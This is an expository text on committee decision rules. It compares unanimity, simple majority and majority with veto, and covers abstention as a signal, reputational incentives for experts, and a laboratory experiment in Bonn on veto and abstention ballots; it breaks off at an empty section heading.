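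With a quorum of five in a group of nine, an abstention is pivotal when exactly four others vote yes. In the plain-language account *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?*, Bouton describes this as counting abstentions as noes rather than yeses. The limit on abstentions must be more than zero, or every member would have to vote yes, and less than the whole group, or any number of members could abstain without effect.

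### When one piece of evidence is enough

Some evidence is strong enough to justify refusal even if every other member's evidence is positive. Such a decisive signal makes a veto the right response for a common-value member. Let *D* be how many times likelier a negative result is for a bad proposal than for a good one, and let *E* be how many times likelier a positive result is for a good proposal than for a bad one. With *n* members, equal initial odds and equally bad errors, a negative result is decisive if

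*D* ≥ *E*ⁿ⁻¹.

The left side is the weight of one negative result, and the right side is the combined weight of *n* − 1 positive ones. With nine members and a test that is right 70 percent of the time, *D* is 2.33 and *E*⁸ is about 879, so the condition is far from met.

Now suppose each member searches for a flaw that is hard to find. The search gives a negative result for 30 percent of bad proposals and, as a false alarm, for 1 percent of good ones, so *D* is 30. A positive result is weak evidence because it occurs for 99 percent of good proposals and 70 percent of bad ones, so *E* is about 1.41. With nine members, *E*⁸ is about 16, which is less than *D*. One negative result against eight positive ones therefore leaves the proposal about 65 percent likely to be bad, so a member who finds the flaw should veto.

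Unanimity works well in this case. The group approves 4 percent of bad proposals and refuses 9 percent of good ones, the same as under majority with veto. If the members voted on their own results under a simple majority without a veto, they would approve 90 percent of bad proposals, because it would be rare for five of the nine to find the flaw. The argument against unanimity therefore applies when evidence is weak and spread across many members. A body needs the veto when a serious hazard will show up in only one or two members' tests.

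With eleven members, *E*¹⁰ is 32, which is more than 30, so one negative result is no longer decisive, but two are because they easily outweigh nine positives. The best quorum for this group is therefore ten yes votes out of eleven. If the quorum stayed at a simple majority of six, some members with positive results would vote no to make up for the lenient threshold, and the votes would no longer accurately reflect the evidence.

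The condition also depends on the test's quality. If the false-alarm rate is 3 percent instead of 1 percent, *D* falls to 10 and *E*⁸ to about 14, so a negative result isn't decisive even with nine members. A member who comes across an unexpected danger may have no reliable false-alarm rate, and so can't tell whether the evidence meets the condition.

### When wrong approvals cost more

The calculations so far treat the two errors as equally bad, which few people would accept for a criminal trial or a dangerous product. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* cites the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that convicting the innocent is the worse error, and says that requiring more votes for conviction seems a natural response. The paper uses the term "Jury Paradox" for the finding that under unanimity the risk of a wrong conviction never falls to zero, however large the jury.

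If a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, negative evidence should count ten times as much. The hard-to-find flaw then justifies a veto in any group of up to 17 members, because its weight of 300 (ten times 30) exceeds *E*¹⁶, which is 256. For the original test that is right 70 percent of the time, one negative result is still far from decisive, but the group should now require six positive results out of nine instead of five. Honest voting is again the best choice if approval requires six votes.

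The greater loss also makes doubters under unanimity more willing to vote no. Solving the indifference condition with the right side multiplied by ten gives *x* = 0.35, less than half its earlier value.

| Cost of a wrong approval | Rule for nine members | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a wrong refusal | Unanimity | 48% | 20% |
| Same as a wrong refusal | Majority with veto, quorum of 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
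| Ten times a wrong refusal | Unanimity | 86% | 0.4% |
| Ten times a wrong refusal | Majority with veto, quorum of 6 | 27% | 2.5% |

Unanimity now lets through fewer bad proposals than majority with veto, because it refuses almost everything. This reverses the result for when both errors are equally bad. If a wrong refusal counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong approval as a loss of 10, refusing both a good and a bad proposal gives a total loss of 1. For the same two proposals, the average total loss is 0.90 under unanimity, barely an improvement, and 0.52 under majority with veto. Cautious members who accept the tenfold ratio should therefore still prefer majority with veto. Someone who cares only about wrong approvals should prefer unanimity, but would do better still by refusing every proposal without a vote.

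### Two dominance theorems

In their 2014 paper, Bouton and colleagues prove that the advantage of majority with veto over unanimity doesn't depend on the particular numbers. They consider it right to approve a proposal if it is good and no member has a private reason to oppose it. Majority with veto produces the right decision at least as often as either unanimity or simple majority, for every group size, every quality of evidence and every probability, short of certainty, that a member has such a reason. It does strictly better than unanimity unless negative evidence is decisive, and strictly better than simple majority unless no member can have a private reason to oppose and negative evidence is too weak for anyone to want a veto.

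The proof has two cases. If a private-value member is present, both veto rules lead to refusal, as they should, while a simple majority may approve. If none is present, members with three options can copy any behavior possible under unanimity or simple majority by leaving one option unused. Andrew McLennan showed in 1998 that when everyone wants the same outcome, the best joint way of voting is also an equilibrium, meaning that no member gains by departing from it. The best equilibrium with three options is therefore at least as good as the best with two.

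The other theorem is that, once members have seen their own evidence, none expects to do worse under majority with veto than under unanimity, and some expect to do better unless negative evidence is decisive. Private-value members are indifferent, since they can block the proposal either way. A member with negative evidence expects unanimity to be no better than certain refusal, which they can still secure with a veto. A member with positive evidence gains because the group refuses fewer good proposals. In the committee of nine with equal costs, a member with a negative test expects an error 30 percent of the time under unanimity, and one with a positive test 38 percent. Under majority with veto, both figures fall to 9.9 percent. Bouton and colleagues conclude that a body using unanimity should meet little resistance to changing its rule.

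The published article adds that, for any given kind of evidence, a rule with some quorum *k* does at least as well as any other rule that protects every member's veto. But no single *k* is best for every kind of evidence, so a body that votes on many different matters under one rule will use the wrong quorum for some of them.

These results assume that members know how reliable their evidence is, that they get it at no cost, and that their tests err independently. If all nine members had read the same test report, their votes would reflect only one piece of evidence, and both unanimity and majority with veto would err 30 percent of the time. The working paper also leaves open how giving every member a veto affects their willingness to gather evidence. A member who expects someone else to veto anyway has less reason to pay for a careful test.

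The comparison in the theorems also uses the better of two equilibria. In the other, nobody votes a plain no. Every proposal that isn't vetoed then gets nine yes votes, so switching one of them to no wouldn't change the outcome, and members keep choosing between yes and veto as they would under unanimity, with the same 34 percent error. Bouton and colleagues consider this equilibrium unlikely because it is worse for the members and unstable. If doubters occasionally vote no by accident, the other eight members could split four to four. This is more likely when the proposal is bad, so a member with negative evidence would strictly prefer no to yes. The argument is plausible, but a committee used to consensus might take a long time to break the habit.

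The main theorems also assume that common-value members agree on how much evidence is enough. The article relaxes this assumption for a group of three in which some members are more cautious than others. In one example, cautious members will accept a proposal only if all three tests are positive, so they veto after a negative test and vote no after a positive one. A no from a cautious member therefore means that the member's test was positive, and colleagues who don't know how cautious the member is could easily misread it. If two of the three members are cautious, the proposal gets only one yes and fails even when all three tests are positive and everyone would want it approved. Majority with veto still beat unanimity at every combination of values that Bouton and colleagues checked on a fine grid, but it no longer guaranteed the best decision. For large groups with varied levels of caution,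 they prove that its decisions again come close to the ideal.

### If members can talk first

The main objection to the 1998 result, and to the rule built on it, is that real committees discuss proposals before they vote. If nine members can report their test results, they can count the positives and then all vote the same way. The committee then loses no information by requiring unanimity, because the members have already shared what they know.

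Peter Coughlan developed the objection in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), using two modified versions of the model. In one, jurors communicate before voting. In the other, a jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and a split jury leads to a mistrial and a new vote. He found general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium in each version, and showed that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

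In the example with the nine tests, the mistrial matters because a member with a negative test can vote no without settling the matter. The group will simply vote again. If each round brought new, independent evidence, all nine honest votes would agree in about 4 percent of rounds. The group would need about 25 rounds on average, but it would be wrong only about once in 2,000 decisions. A body that can easily keep running new tests might accept the delay. If the members can only re-examine the old results, another vote adds no information.

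The version with communication requires members to have very similar preferences. According to Bouton and colleagues, Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen showed in 2006 that when members are unsure of one another's preferences, veto power makes it especially hard to get them to reveal their evidence truthfully. Suppose one member would approve after five positive tests out of nine and suspects that a colleague would insist on seven. If the first member's test is negative, that member has a reason to keep quiet about it, because reporting it might provoke a veto. Feddersen had already told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

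This reply to Coughlan also applies to majority with veto, which gives the strict colleague the same power to block. The advantage of majority with veto is that members can still report some of their evidence through their votes when discussion has failed. The 2014 paper points out that simple majority also has a weakness, because a private-value member who can't block the proposal has an incentive to claim negative evidence to turn the others against it, whereas a member with a veto doesn't need to lie.

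Bouton and colleagues concede that if common-value members share the same standard and communication is free, either rule has equilibria in which everyone tells the truth and the group makes the best decision. Majority with veto then only formalizes what discussion would have achieved. But they argue that many bodies don't meet these conditions. Members may be short of time, lack the technical background to understand one another's evidence, or have interests that make their statements hard to believe. Bouton adds that revealing classified evidence may be illegal.

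Their example is the UN Security Council in the months before the Rwandan genocide of 1994. By March, several key actors knew of militia training, weapons caches and the registration of Tutsis in the capital, but later evidence shows that they didn't share this intelligence with the Council when it made its main decisions. The case is good evidence that members of a body with vetoes can withhold vital facts, but much weaker evidence that a different ballot would have brought those facts out. If a no vote didn't block a decision, a government could have used one to warn the Council without exposing its sources. But a government that preferred the others not to know could still have voted in a way that revealed nothing.

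## The theory of voting to be heard

People outside the meeting also look at how members voted. A sponsor planning the next proposal looks at who hesitated over the last one. A national parliament checks whether its minister followed instructions, a court may ask what a director knew, and investors or the public may look for signs that the experts disagreed. A member who expects this scrutiny can have a reason to dissent even when their vote cannot change the result. Economists call this signalling, and most of their models concern elections.

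### Votes as messages in elections

In Thomas Piketty's *Voting as Communicating* (2000), voters choose among three policies, A, B and C, in two referendums. The first is between A and C, and the second is between the winner and B. The voters want the same outcome but hold different information, so they can learn from the first result before voting in the second. In *Pivots Versus Signals in Elections* (2007), Meirowitz and Shotts point out that a message in this model matters only if a single vote tips the second referendum. That is rare, as is tipping the first, so the voter is comparing two ways of being pivotal.

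In *Signaling and election motivations in a voting model with common values* (Razin 2003), the winning candidate sets policy after seeing the vote totals, so a landslide and a narrow win can lead to different policies. As Meirowitz and Shotts describe the results, the model has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, voters with evidence for liberal policies tend to vote for the liberal candidate, although their behavior approaches coin flipping as the electorate grows. In the other, the same evidence makes them more likely to vote for the conservative. This second equilibrium can persist because the winner expects this behavior and interprets the totals accordingly. The meaning of a tally therefore depends on the equilibrium, and someone who doesn't know which one applies can conclude the opposite of what voters meant.

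*A Signaling Model of Repeated Elections* (Shotts, 2006) shows how abstaining can signal moderate views. Candidates in a second election use the first result to estimate what voters want. A vote for either side in the first election would encourage them to move toward that side, whereas abstaining encourages them to stay near the middle. Centrists therefore abstain in the first election, even though voting is no burden and they prefer one of the two alternatives.

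Meirowitz and Shotts removed abstention to see how voters weigh the present result against the message their votes send. In their example with three voters, each voter's ideal policy is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The first election is between policies fixed at 0 and 0.5. Two candidates then use the vote totals to estimate the middle voter's position, and both adopt the estimated position.

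A voter who cared only about the first election would vote for 0.5 if their ideal policy was above 0.25, the midpoint between 0 and 0.5. If only the second election mattered, the dividing line would be 0.5. For voters who care about both, it is about 0.35. For a voter at 0.35, voting for 0.5 improves the expected result of the first election by about 0.09 and worsens that of the second by about the same amount. Someone with an ideal policy of 0.3 prefers 0.5 to 0 but votes for 0 to keep the next candidates from moving too far right.

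As the electorate grows, people eventually vote only to send a message, as if the first election were a poll. A single vote has less effect on both the result and the message in a larger electorate, but its chance of breaking a tie shrinks much faster than its share of the total. If each of the other voters supports a given side with probability 40 percent, one vote in a group of 15 has a 16 percent chance of breaking a tie and makes up a fifteenth of the total. In a group of 1,001, its chance of breaking a tie is about 3 in 100 billion, but it still makes up about a thousandth of the total.

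The size of the group also affects centrist abstention. *Abstention and signaling in large repeated elections* (Hummel, 2011) showed that when voting is free, some voters abstain in any finite electorate, but the proportion who do falls toward zero as the electorate grows. An approval committee is small, so its members can't ignore the chance of changing the result the way voters in a national election reasonably might.

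### Weighing the message against defeat

Consider a member who disapproves of part of a proposal but wants it to pass. Let *s* be the value to this member of the message an abstention sends, and *c* the cost to the member if the proposal fails. Let *q* be the probability that moving from yes to abstention causes the defeat. The member should abstain if

*s* > *qc*.

If the harm from defeat would be 50 times the value of the message, abstaining makes sense only when the chance of causing defeat is below 2 percent. The same test applies to moving from abstention to no, where *s* is the extra value of the stronger message and *q* is the chance that this move causes defeat. A member should also compare yes with no directly, since a no may be worthwhile even when an abstention isn't.

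The step probabilities for the committee of three show how the counting rule affects this choice. Suppose the member loses 9 units from a defeat, gains 2 from the message of an abstention, and gains 4.5 from the message of a no vote.

| Counting rule | Expected cost of abstaining instead of voting yes | Further cost of voting no | This member's best vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 3 | 2 | yes |
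| Absolute majority | 4 | 0 | no |
| Abstention counted as yes | 0 | 4 | abstention |

A person with the same doubt votes differently under each rule. Under a simple majority, they lose more by abstaining or voting no than the message is worth, so they vote yes. If abstentions count as yes votes, they lose nothing by abstaining, so they abstain. Under an absolute majority, they lose 4 by either abstaining or voting no, but the message is worth 2 if they abstain and 4.5 if they vote no, so they vote no.

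Under an absolute majority rule, abstaining therefore hurts a proposal's chances as much as voting no. A member might still prefer the milder message of an abstention if a no would offend an ally or break an agreement.

The order of voting also matters. In a roll call, the last member to vote knows whether their vote is pivotal, so their *q* is either 0 or 1, while members who vote earlier have to guess. If the proposal already has enough votes to pass, the last member can dissent without blocking it.

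Members' guesses also depend on one another. In the committee of fifteen, seven members supported the proposal and three opposed it under a simple majority, so it would still pass if three supporters abstained, but a fourth abstention would defeat it. Suppose all seven have the same doubt and care one-twentieth as much about sending the message by abstaining as about passing the proposal. If they can't coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each abstains with a probability of about 16 percent. The proposal then fails 1.6 percent of the time, although all seven want it to pass.

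There is also a much worse equilibrium in which all seven supporters abstain. A member who expects the other six to abstain knows that a lone yes can't beat three no votes, so abstaining seems harmless. The supporters can avoid both problems by agreeing beforehand that exactly three of them will abstain. But a reader who doesn't know about the agreement will then underestimate how many members had the doubt.

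### What a reader can infer

The harm a member risks by abstaining helps readers judge how strongly the member feels. Suppose members' concerns range evenly from 0 to 10, and members abstain only if their concern exceeds the harm they expect from doing so. If the expected harm is 4, those who abstain have concerns between 4 and 10, or 7 on average. If it is zero, everyone with the slightest concern abstains, and the average is 5. A rule that makes dissent safe therefore leads to more dissent but makes each abstention less informative.

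Making dissent riskier doesn't fully solve this. Members weigh the value of sending a message against how much they would mind defeat, and they differ on both. A member may abstain because of a grave worry or because defeat wouldn't bother them, and an outsider who sees only the abstention can't tell which.

*Voting as communicating* (McMurray, 2017) studies a related problem in elections. The winning candidate can't see how strong a voter's opinion is or how good the evidence behind it is, so they treat each vote as average. A left vote from someone with a mild opinion or weak evidence therefore pushes policy too far left. Because of this problem, which McMurray calls the signaling voter's curse, such voters abstain even though they lean toward one side and voting is free. The curse doesn't require any chance of breaking a tie, unlike the swing voter's curse, which made uninformed committee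 members defer to better-informed colleagues. It could therefore also discourage people from signing petitions or attending protests.

In McMurray's model, compulsory voting would make decisions worse, because abstention gives more weight to the votes of people with better evidence and stronger views. The result depends on voters wanting the same outcome and on candidates understanding why people abstain. Readers of a committee's minutes often don't know why members abstained. If 20 abstentions divide equally among mild opposition, lack of evidence, conflicts of interest and a wish to avoid blame, only five express opposition. Recording conflicts and lack of evidence separately would leave ten unexplained abstentions, and five of those would still come from members avoiding blame.

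The counting rule can make an abstention even harder to interpret. Under an absolute majority, the minutes list opponents who abstained to defeat the proposal together with doubters who hoped it would pass but misjudged the count.

### Other ways to record a doubt

Members could avoid the risk of defeat by voting yes and attaching a written reservation that explains their objection. The vote still counts fully, so *q* is zero under every rule. A body could also require members to give reasons for abstaining, which would separate ignorance from opposition, at least when members are honest. But giving reasons wouldn't reduce the abstention's effect on the margin.

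Like an abstention that doesn't affect the result, a written reservation lets a member express doubt without risking defeat, and the member can file one after every meeting. But a written reason can contain evidence that others can check. If a member reports that a safety test failed and explains how to repeat it, readers can believe the report even though the member didn't risk defeat. A vague statement of "concerns" gives them nothing to check. A written reason also creates a risk for its author, since a court or an angry investor could later ask why the member voted yes despite knowing of the failed test.

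Graded ballots let voters express more than a yes or no without writing out their views. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (Kemm, 2023) describes a method by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki in which voters grade each candidate and the median grade becomes the result. If the committee of fifteen gave seven positive, five neutral and three negative grades, the median would be neutral. That describes opinion well enough, but the committee would still need a rule for turning grades into a decision on whether to approve the proposal.

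More grades also don't necessarily make voting easier. In Kemm's four-grade example, 21 students choose between a zoo and a high ropes course. All but one prefer the ropes course, yet the zoo gets the better median grade. If one of the eager students had stayed home, the ropes course would have won. Kemm notes that Balinski and Laraki proved this can't happen with three grades.

For a single proposal, a body could add a "yes with reservations" option and count it as a full yes. Members could then register a doubt without helping to defeat the proposal. Since choosing this option still means endorsing the proposal, it also avoids a problem with counting abstentions as yes votes, which is that a proposal can pass when nobody endorses it. The option would probably become common because choosing it has so little downside for members. A body that wants to distinguish serious doubts from routine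 caution would also need to ask for reasons.

### When members' reputations are at stake

For experts, being heard can also be embarrassing if it reveals disagreement. In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2005) model members who care about both the decision and appearing competent. A competent member always assesses the project correctly, while an incompetent one does no better than a coin toss. Nobody knows which members are competent. Because two competent members would always agree, disagreement shows that at least one member is incompetent.

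Suppose a committee has two members, each with an even chance of being competent, and it approves a project only if both assess it favorably. If outsiders learn that the members agreed, the probability that a given member is competent rises to 60 percent. If they learn that the members disagreed, it falls to 33 percent. If they learn only that the project was refused, it falls to 45 percent, because they can't tell whether one member or both assessed it unfavorably.

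Publishing votes doesn't necessarily reveal disagreement. If the two members disagree, the one who favors the project can vote no too, since the project will fail anyway. Both then keep the 45 percent rating instead of falling to 33. Visser and Swank quote a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Frederick Schultz, who wanted members to argue in meetings but "close ranks in public". They also cite research showing that only 8 percent of votes on policy directives in the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, were dissents between 1966 and 1996, although real disagreement was more common.

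Reputation can also distort the decision. Outsiders who see an approval infer that the members agreed and rate each as 60 percent likely to be competent. Two members who privately disagree could get that higher rating by approving a project that their evidence doesn't justify. Visser and Swank find that the members most concerned about their reputations have the strongest incentive to play down bad news. If members can't distort their evidence, a unanimity rule helps because it lets the member who cares least about reputation block the project. If they can, the best rule has to balance that protection against the rule's effect on what members tell one another before the vote.

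*Decision Making in Committees* (Levy 2007), by contrast, finds that secrecy makes members more likely to vote for the outcome the voting rule already favors, because outsiders who see only the decision judge each member by what the group did. If a reform needs a supermajority, members vote against it more often when votes are secret, so under such a rule committees that publish votes accept more reforms. Secrecy can still produce better decisions when combined with a suitable voting rule.

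The two models also start from different assumptions. Visser and Swank's experts don't know their own ability but can talk before voting, whereas Levy's know their ability but can't talk. A real committee may fall somewhere between, so a body can't rely on either model alone to decide whether to publish its votes. In another article, *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts*, Levy (2007) describes the broader tradeoff. Publicity makes members more accountable but can also lead them to hide their private views and vote with popular sentiment in mind.

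A voter's reputation can also depend on how each vote looks later. Midjord, Rodríguez and Valasek (2017) model this in *Voting in large committees with disesteem payoffs*, where an expert loses esteem by voting for an innovation that fails or against one that proves beneficial. They find that the model's predictions are sensitive to its assumptions about the experts' evidence. In practice, the two kinds of blame may be unequal, because people can see an approved product fail but may never learn whether a refused one would have worked. If so, an expert who fears blame has more reason to vote no than yes, and abstaining may look safer than either.

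Rewarding members for voting correctly can keep their information out of the vote. Suppose a proposal has an 80 percent chance of being good, and each member has a test that is right 70 percent of the time. After a negative test, the chance that the proposal is good is still 63 percent. A member who wants only to have voted correctly will vote yes whatever the test shows, so even nine negative tests would produce nine yes votes. In later work, Midjord and Rodríguez Barraquer find that rewards for matching the truth are generally not enough to pool members' information reliably. Rewards can do so if their size also depends on which option the committee chose and whether that choice was correct.

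Publication can change where members disagree as well as how often. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that experts forced to publish transcripts will hold private meetings beforehand. The published meeting would then show a consensus reached elsewhere. But publication may encourage a delegate to dissent openly if the delegate's home audience rewards resistance.

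### Predictions for voting records

Changes in a counting rule can help test the theory. If a body stops counting abstentions as no votes, a no vote becomes more likely to defeat a proposal than an abstention. Members who want to dissent without defeating the proposal should then abstain more often relative to voting no. The Italian Senate's 2017 rule change is one chance to check this, though party discipline may hide the effect.

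Dissent should also be more common when members expect a proposal to pass easily. Researchers can't test this using the final margin, because dissent reduces it. They would need an estimate of support from before the vote, such as the number of members who had publicly declared support. In a roll call, they could also check whether members dissent more often after the proposal has enough votes to pass.

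Other patterns could help distinguish the reasons for abstaining. Members who abstain for lack of evidence should do so less often after a detailed briefing. Publishing the votes should make little difference to them, but it should affect members who abstain to avoid blame. Delegates who abstain to please voters at home should do so more often before a home election, even if the expected margin stays the same. Mild opponents would be expected to criticize the proposal in speeches or written statements, and members with conflicts of interest to abstain repeatedly on the same subjects.

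Even a complete voting record leaves out proposals that never reached a vote. Sponsors who expect defeat often withdraw or revise their text, so the recorded votes will include too many proposals that were likely to pass, on which members could dissent at little risk. A researcher who ignored the withdrawn proposals could conclude that members dissent freely, when they had mostly waited until the risk was low.

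## Laboratory experiments on dissent, veto and abstention

In a laboratory, every proposal reaches a vote, and researchers know which proposals are good and what evidence each member holds. They can therefore count wrong approvals and wrong refusals, which they can rarely do from voting records. The drawback is that the voters are usually students playing for small sums, and the proposals usually concern jars of colored balls.

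In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey found that subjects often voted against their own evidence under unanimity. Contrary to the theory, however, their mock juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. They explained the discrepancy with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people sometimes choose the wrong option, and do so more often when the mistake matters less to them. Under unanimity, such mistakes defeat more proposals than they pass, because a single mistaken no is enough to defeat a proposal, while a mistaken yes usually changes nothing. If each of nine supporters has a 5 percent chance of voting no by mistake, 37 percent of the proposals that all nine support will fail.

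Those subjects had only two options. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) added a third in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, which they describe as the first laboratory comparison of different rules that give every member a veto.

### Two jars and nine voters

The experiment took place at the University of Bonn between June and September 2012. It had 48 sessions of 18 students each, 864 in all, and no student took part twice. Each session lasted 50 rounds. In each round, the computer randomly divided the 18 students into two groups of nine and picked a blue or a red jar for each group with equal probability.

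The blue jar stands for a good proposal and the red jar for a bad one, though the instructions mentioned only jars and balls. Each subject privately saw one ball from the group's jar. The nine then voted simultaneously, without talking, on which jar they had. Choosing blue amounts to approving the proposal, and choosing red keeps the status quo.

Each group member earned 100 talers, worth 2.50 euros, if the group chose correctly, and 10 talers if it didn't. The experimenters paid for five rounds picked at random, so a wrong decision cost each member 22.5 cents on average. After every round, subjects learned the vote totals and the true color of the jar.

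Bouton and colleagues tested simple majority, unanimity, majority with veto, and a second version of majority with veto that labeled the buttons differently. They tested each rule in two settings. In the first, the ball's color matched the jar's 70 percent of the time, as in the theoretical example of nine members with one test each. In the second, 99 percent of the balls in the blue jar were blue, but only 30 percent of those in the red jar were red. This made a red ball a decisive signal, and the probabilities were the same as for the hard-to-find flaw that justified a veto in theory.

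Each combination of rule and evidence had six sessions. The error rates below come from rounds 26 to 50, after subjects had time to learn, and each is based on 300 group decisions.

| Rule | Errors with equally reliable evidence | Predicted | Errors with a decisive negative signal | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 9.9% | 29.3% | 24.2% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 34.0% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
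| Majority with veto | 12.7% | 9.9% | 13.3% | 6.3% |
| Majority with veto, relabeled | 36.3% | 9.9% | 15.7% | 6.3% |

With equally reliable evidence, groups made three times as many errors under unanimity as under majority with veto. The test statistic implies that all six veto sessions had fewer errors than any unanimity session. The error rate under majority with veto was statistically indistinguishable from the rate under simple majority.

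With a decisive signal, simple majority did much worse than the two rules with a veto, which did not differ from each other by a statistically significant amount. Majority with veto, under its original labels, was therefore the only rule that worked well with both kinds of evidence. A body that doesn't know which kind it will face has a good reason to prefer it.

Subjects also mostly voted as the theory predicted. Under majority with veto and equally reliable evidence, 96 percent of those with positive evidence voted yes and 94.5 percent of those with negative evidence voted a plain no. Ninety-one percent of subjects never used the veto in the second half of the session. Subjects avoided the worse equilibrium, in which nobody votes a plain no. However, each session used a single rule throughout, so they had no habit of consensus to unlearn.

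### Too many refusals under unanimity

Under unanimity, participants in Bonn cast more no votes than theory predicts. In equilibrium, 23 percent of members with negative evidence should vote no, but 47 percent did. So did 8 percent of those with positive evidence, when none should have. Bouton and colleagues found that behavior hard to rationalize but point out that it did little harm, since someone else would probably have defeated the proposal anyway.

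These extra no votes changed the kind of error groups made. When most of the nine balls were red, groups almost never approved, although the theory predicted that they would wrongly do so in about 10 to 20 percent of such cases. When five balls were blue and four were red, groups correctly approved only 4 percent of the time, compared with a predicted rate of more than 30 percent. Since nearly all errors were wrong refusals, the overall error rate of 38.3 percent means that groups refused roughly three-quarters of good proposals, compared with the 48 percent that theory predicted.

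Individual behavior helps explain this. Few subjects mixed their votes in the proportions the equilibrium requires. Of those with negative evidence, 31 percent always voted no and 41 percent always voted yes. The second group may have been trying to make up for the first, but under unanimity a single no vote defeats a proposal. Even if everyone else had always voted yes, the subjects who always voted no on negative evidence would have defeated about 58 percent of good proposals.

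This result may somewhat reassure people who mainly fear wrong approvals. Doubters in the experiment went along with the others less often than the theory predicted, and their groups approved few bad proposals. But the error rate under unanimity was 38.3 percent, not much better than the roughly 50 percent that would have resulted from refusing every proposal without a vote.

### When subjects held decisive evidence

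When a red ball was decisive, 84 percent of those who drew one under majority with veto used the veto. Another 12 percent voted a plain no and 3 percent voted yes. At that rate, nearly one in six members of a real body who discovered a serious hazard would fail to block the proposal. Under unanimity, where the equivalent failure was a yes vote, about 10 percent of those with a red ball voted yes.

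Bouton and colleagues suggest that some people may be reluctant to settle a group's decision by themselves. Such a person can object with a plain no and leave the outcome to others. This explanation fits the votes under both rules, but other explanations do too. For example, someone who matched the red ball to the button marked "red" would also have voted a plain no, though only 4 percent of subjects voted that way consistently.

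Twelve percent of subjects with a blue ball also voted a plain no under majority with veto, which neither explanation covers. They may have expected some colleagues to find a hazard but not veto, and voted no to compensate. This works to some extent under this rule, because enough plain no votes can defeat a proposal without a veto.

Subjects compensated more obviously under simple majority, where no one could veto. The theory predicted that 34 percent of subjects with a blue ball would vote no to make up for the lenient threshold, and 33 percent did. If everyone had voted the color of their ball, the error rate would have been 45 percent. Subjects kept it to 29 percent by voting strategically, which is strong evidence that ordinary students can respond to incentives that take several steps to explain. That rate was still twice the error rate under the rules that let one person veto.

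### Renaming the buttons

The worst result for majority with veto came from relabeling the options, which should have made no difference because every combination of votes led to the same decision under both versions. In the relabeled version, the middle option was "abstain" and the veto was "red". Bouton and colleagues named this version Constructive Abstention after the European Union's procedure. The table shows how subjects with negative evidence voted when both colors of ball were equally reliable.

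| Vote | Original button | Share of votes | New button | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | blue | 3.2% | blue | 10.2% |
| Plain no, which doesn't block | red | 94.5% | abstain | 62.2% |
| Veto | veto | 2.3% | red | 27.6% |

The error rate rose from 12.7 to 36.3 percent, which was statistically no better than the rate under unanimity. Most subjects with negative evidence still chose the middle option under its new name, but because a single veto was enough to block a proposal, a minority of subjects could have a large effect. If every subject had vetoed at the average rate, 9 percent of good proposals would have received at least one veto under the original labels and 68 percent under the new ones.

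Bouton and colleagues suggest that some people vote sincerely, meaning they choose the option whose name most obviously matches their evidence. A subject who draws a red ball looks for "red". This leads to a harmless ordinary no vote under the original labels, but to a veto that no other voter can reverse under the new ones. They rejected another explanation, that subjects had settled into the equilibrium that resembles unanimity, because so many used the middle option.

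But sincere voting can't explain everything. Only 6 percent of subjects under the new labels always matched their vote to their ball, and the behavior of the rest varied widely. More people with positive evidence also abstained or vetoed, although the new labels should not have led them to.

When the signal was decisive, groups erred in 15.7 percent of decisions under the new labels and 13.3 percent under the old ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bouton and colleagues had expected the new labels to do better here, because the obvious vote for a subject with a red ball was also the right one. They suggest that the labels had much more influence in the other setting because people fall back on the obvious option when a decision feels complicated. Vetoing on decisive evidence is simple, whereas holding back a veto requires trusting the others to add their evidence to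 yours. The experiment didn't measure how complicated subjects found either task, so this explanation remains a guess.

The two versions also differed by more than two words. The instructions introduced one as majority rule with a veto and the other as unanimity with the possibility of abstention and a majority quorum. Subjects who read "unanimity" may have expected a single objection to be normal, and "abstain" may have sounded like a refusal to use their evidence. The matching colors of balls and buttons probably added to the effect. Evidence in a real committee isn't color-matched to the voting options, although voting "no" is an equally obvious choice for a member with bad news.

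Bouton and colleagues think the labeling effect is probably irrelevant to experienced voters, such as members of the EU Council or the UN Security Council, who are unlikely to be misled by new names for familiar votes. That is plausible for diplomats who use the same procedure every week, but the experiment had no such subjects. The researchers advise less experienced committees to take care over which vote seems the obvious one when some votes carry more weight than others. For a new approval body, the safer ballot would offer "yes", "no" and "veto" and explain that a "no" doesn't block. Calling the blocking vote "no" and asking doubtful members to abstain would repeat the version that failed in the experiment.

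### Letting members talk

The subjects in Bonn couldn't show one another the balls that served as their evidence, so the gap between unanimity and majority with veto shows how much the rule matters when members can't exchange evidence.

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) tested how talking before a vote affects the outcome. As Bouton and colleagues summarize the results, subjects voted strategically when they couldn't communicate, but letting them talk first greatly reduced the effect of the voting rule on decisions, even in cases where the rule should still have mattered in theory. The result supports Peter Coughlan's defense of unanimity, which rested on jurors sharing what they know. It also weakens the case for a third option in any body whose members speak freely and trust what they hear.

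Obstacles such as secrecy and technical complexity keep real committee members from sharing evidence, but laboratory subjects face few of them. Discussion could therefore influence decisions less in a real committee than in Goeree and Yariv's laboratory, and the voting rule could influence them more.

Voting one at a time lets members communicate in a limited way, because later voters see the earlier votes. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, jurors who see a run of votes that contradicts their own evidence may be more aware that their vote could decide the outcome than jurors who all vote at once. But Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione had shown that the equilibrium for simultaneous voting can also be an equilibrium when members vote in sequence. Under a unanimity rule, a roll call therefore doesn't guarantee that a doubter will stop going along with the others.

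### Abstaining in favor of better-informed members

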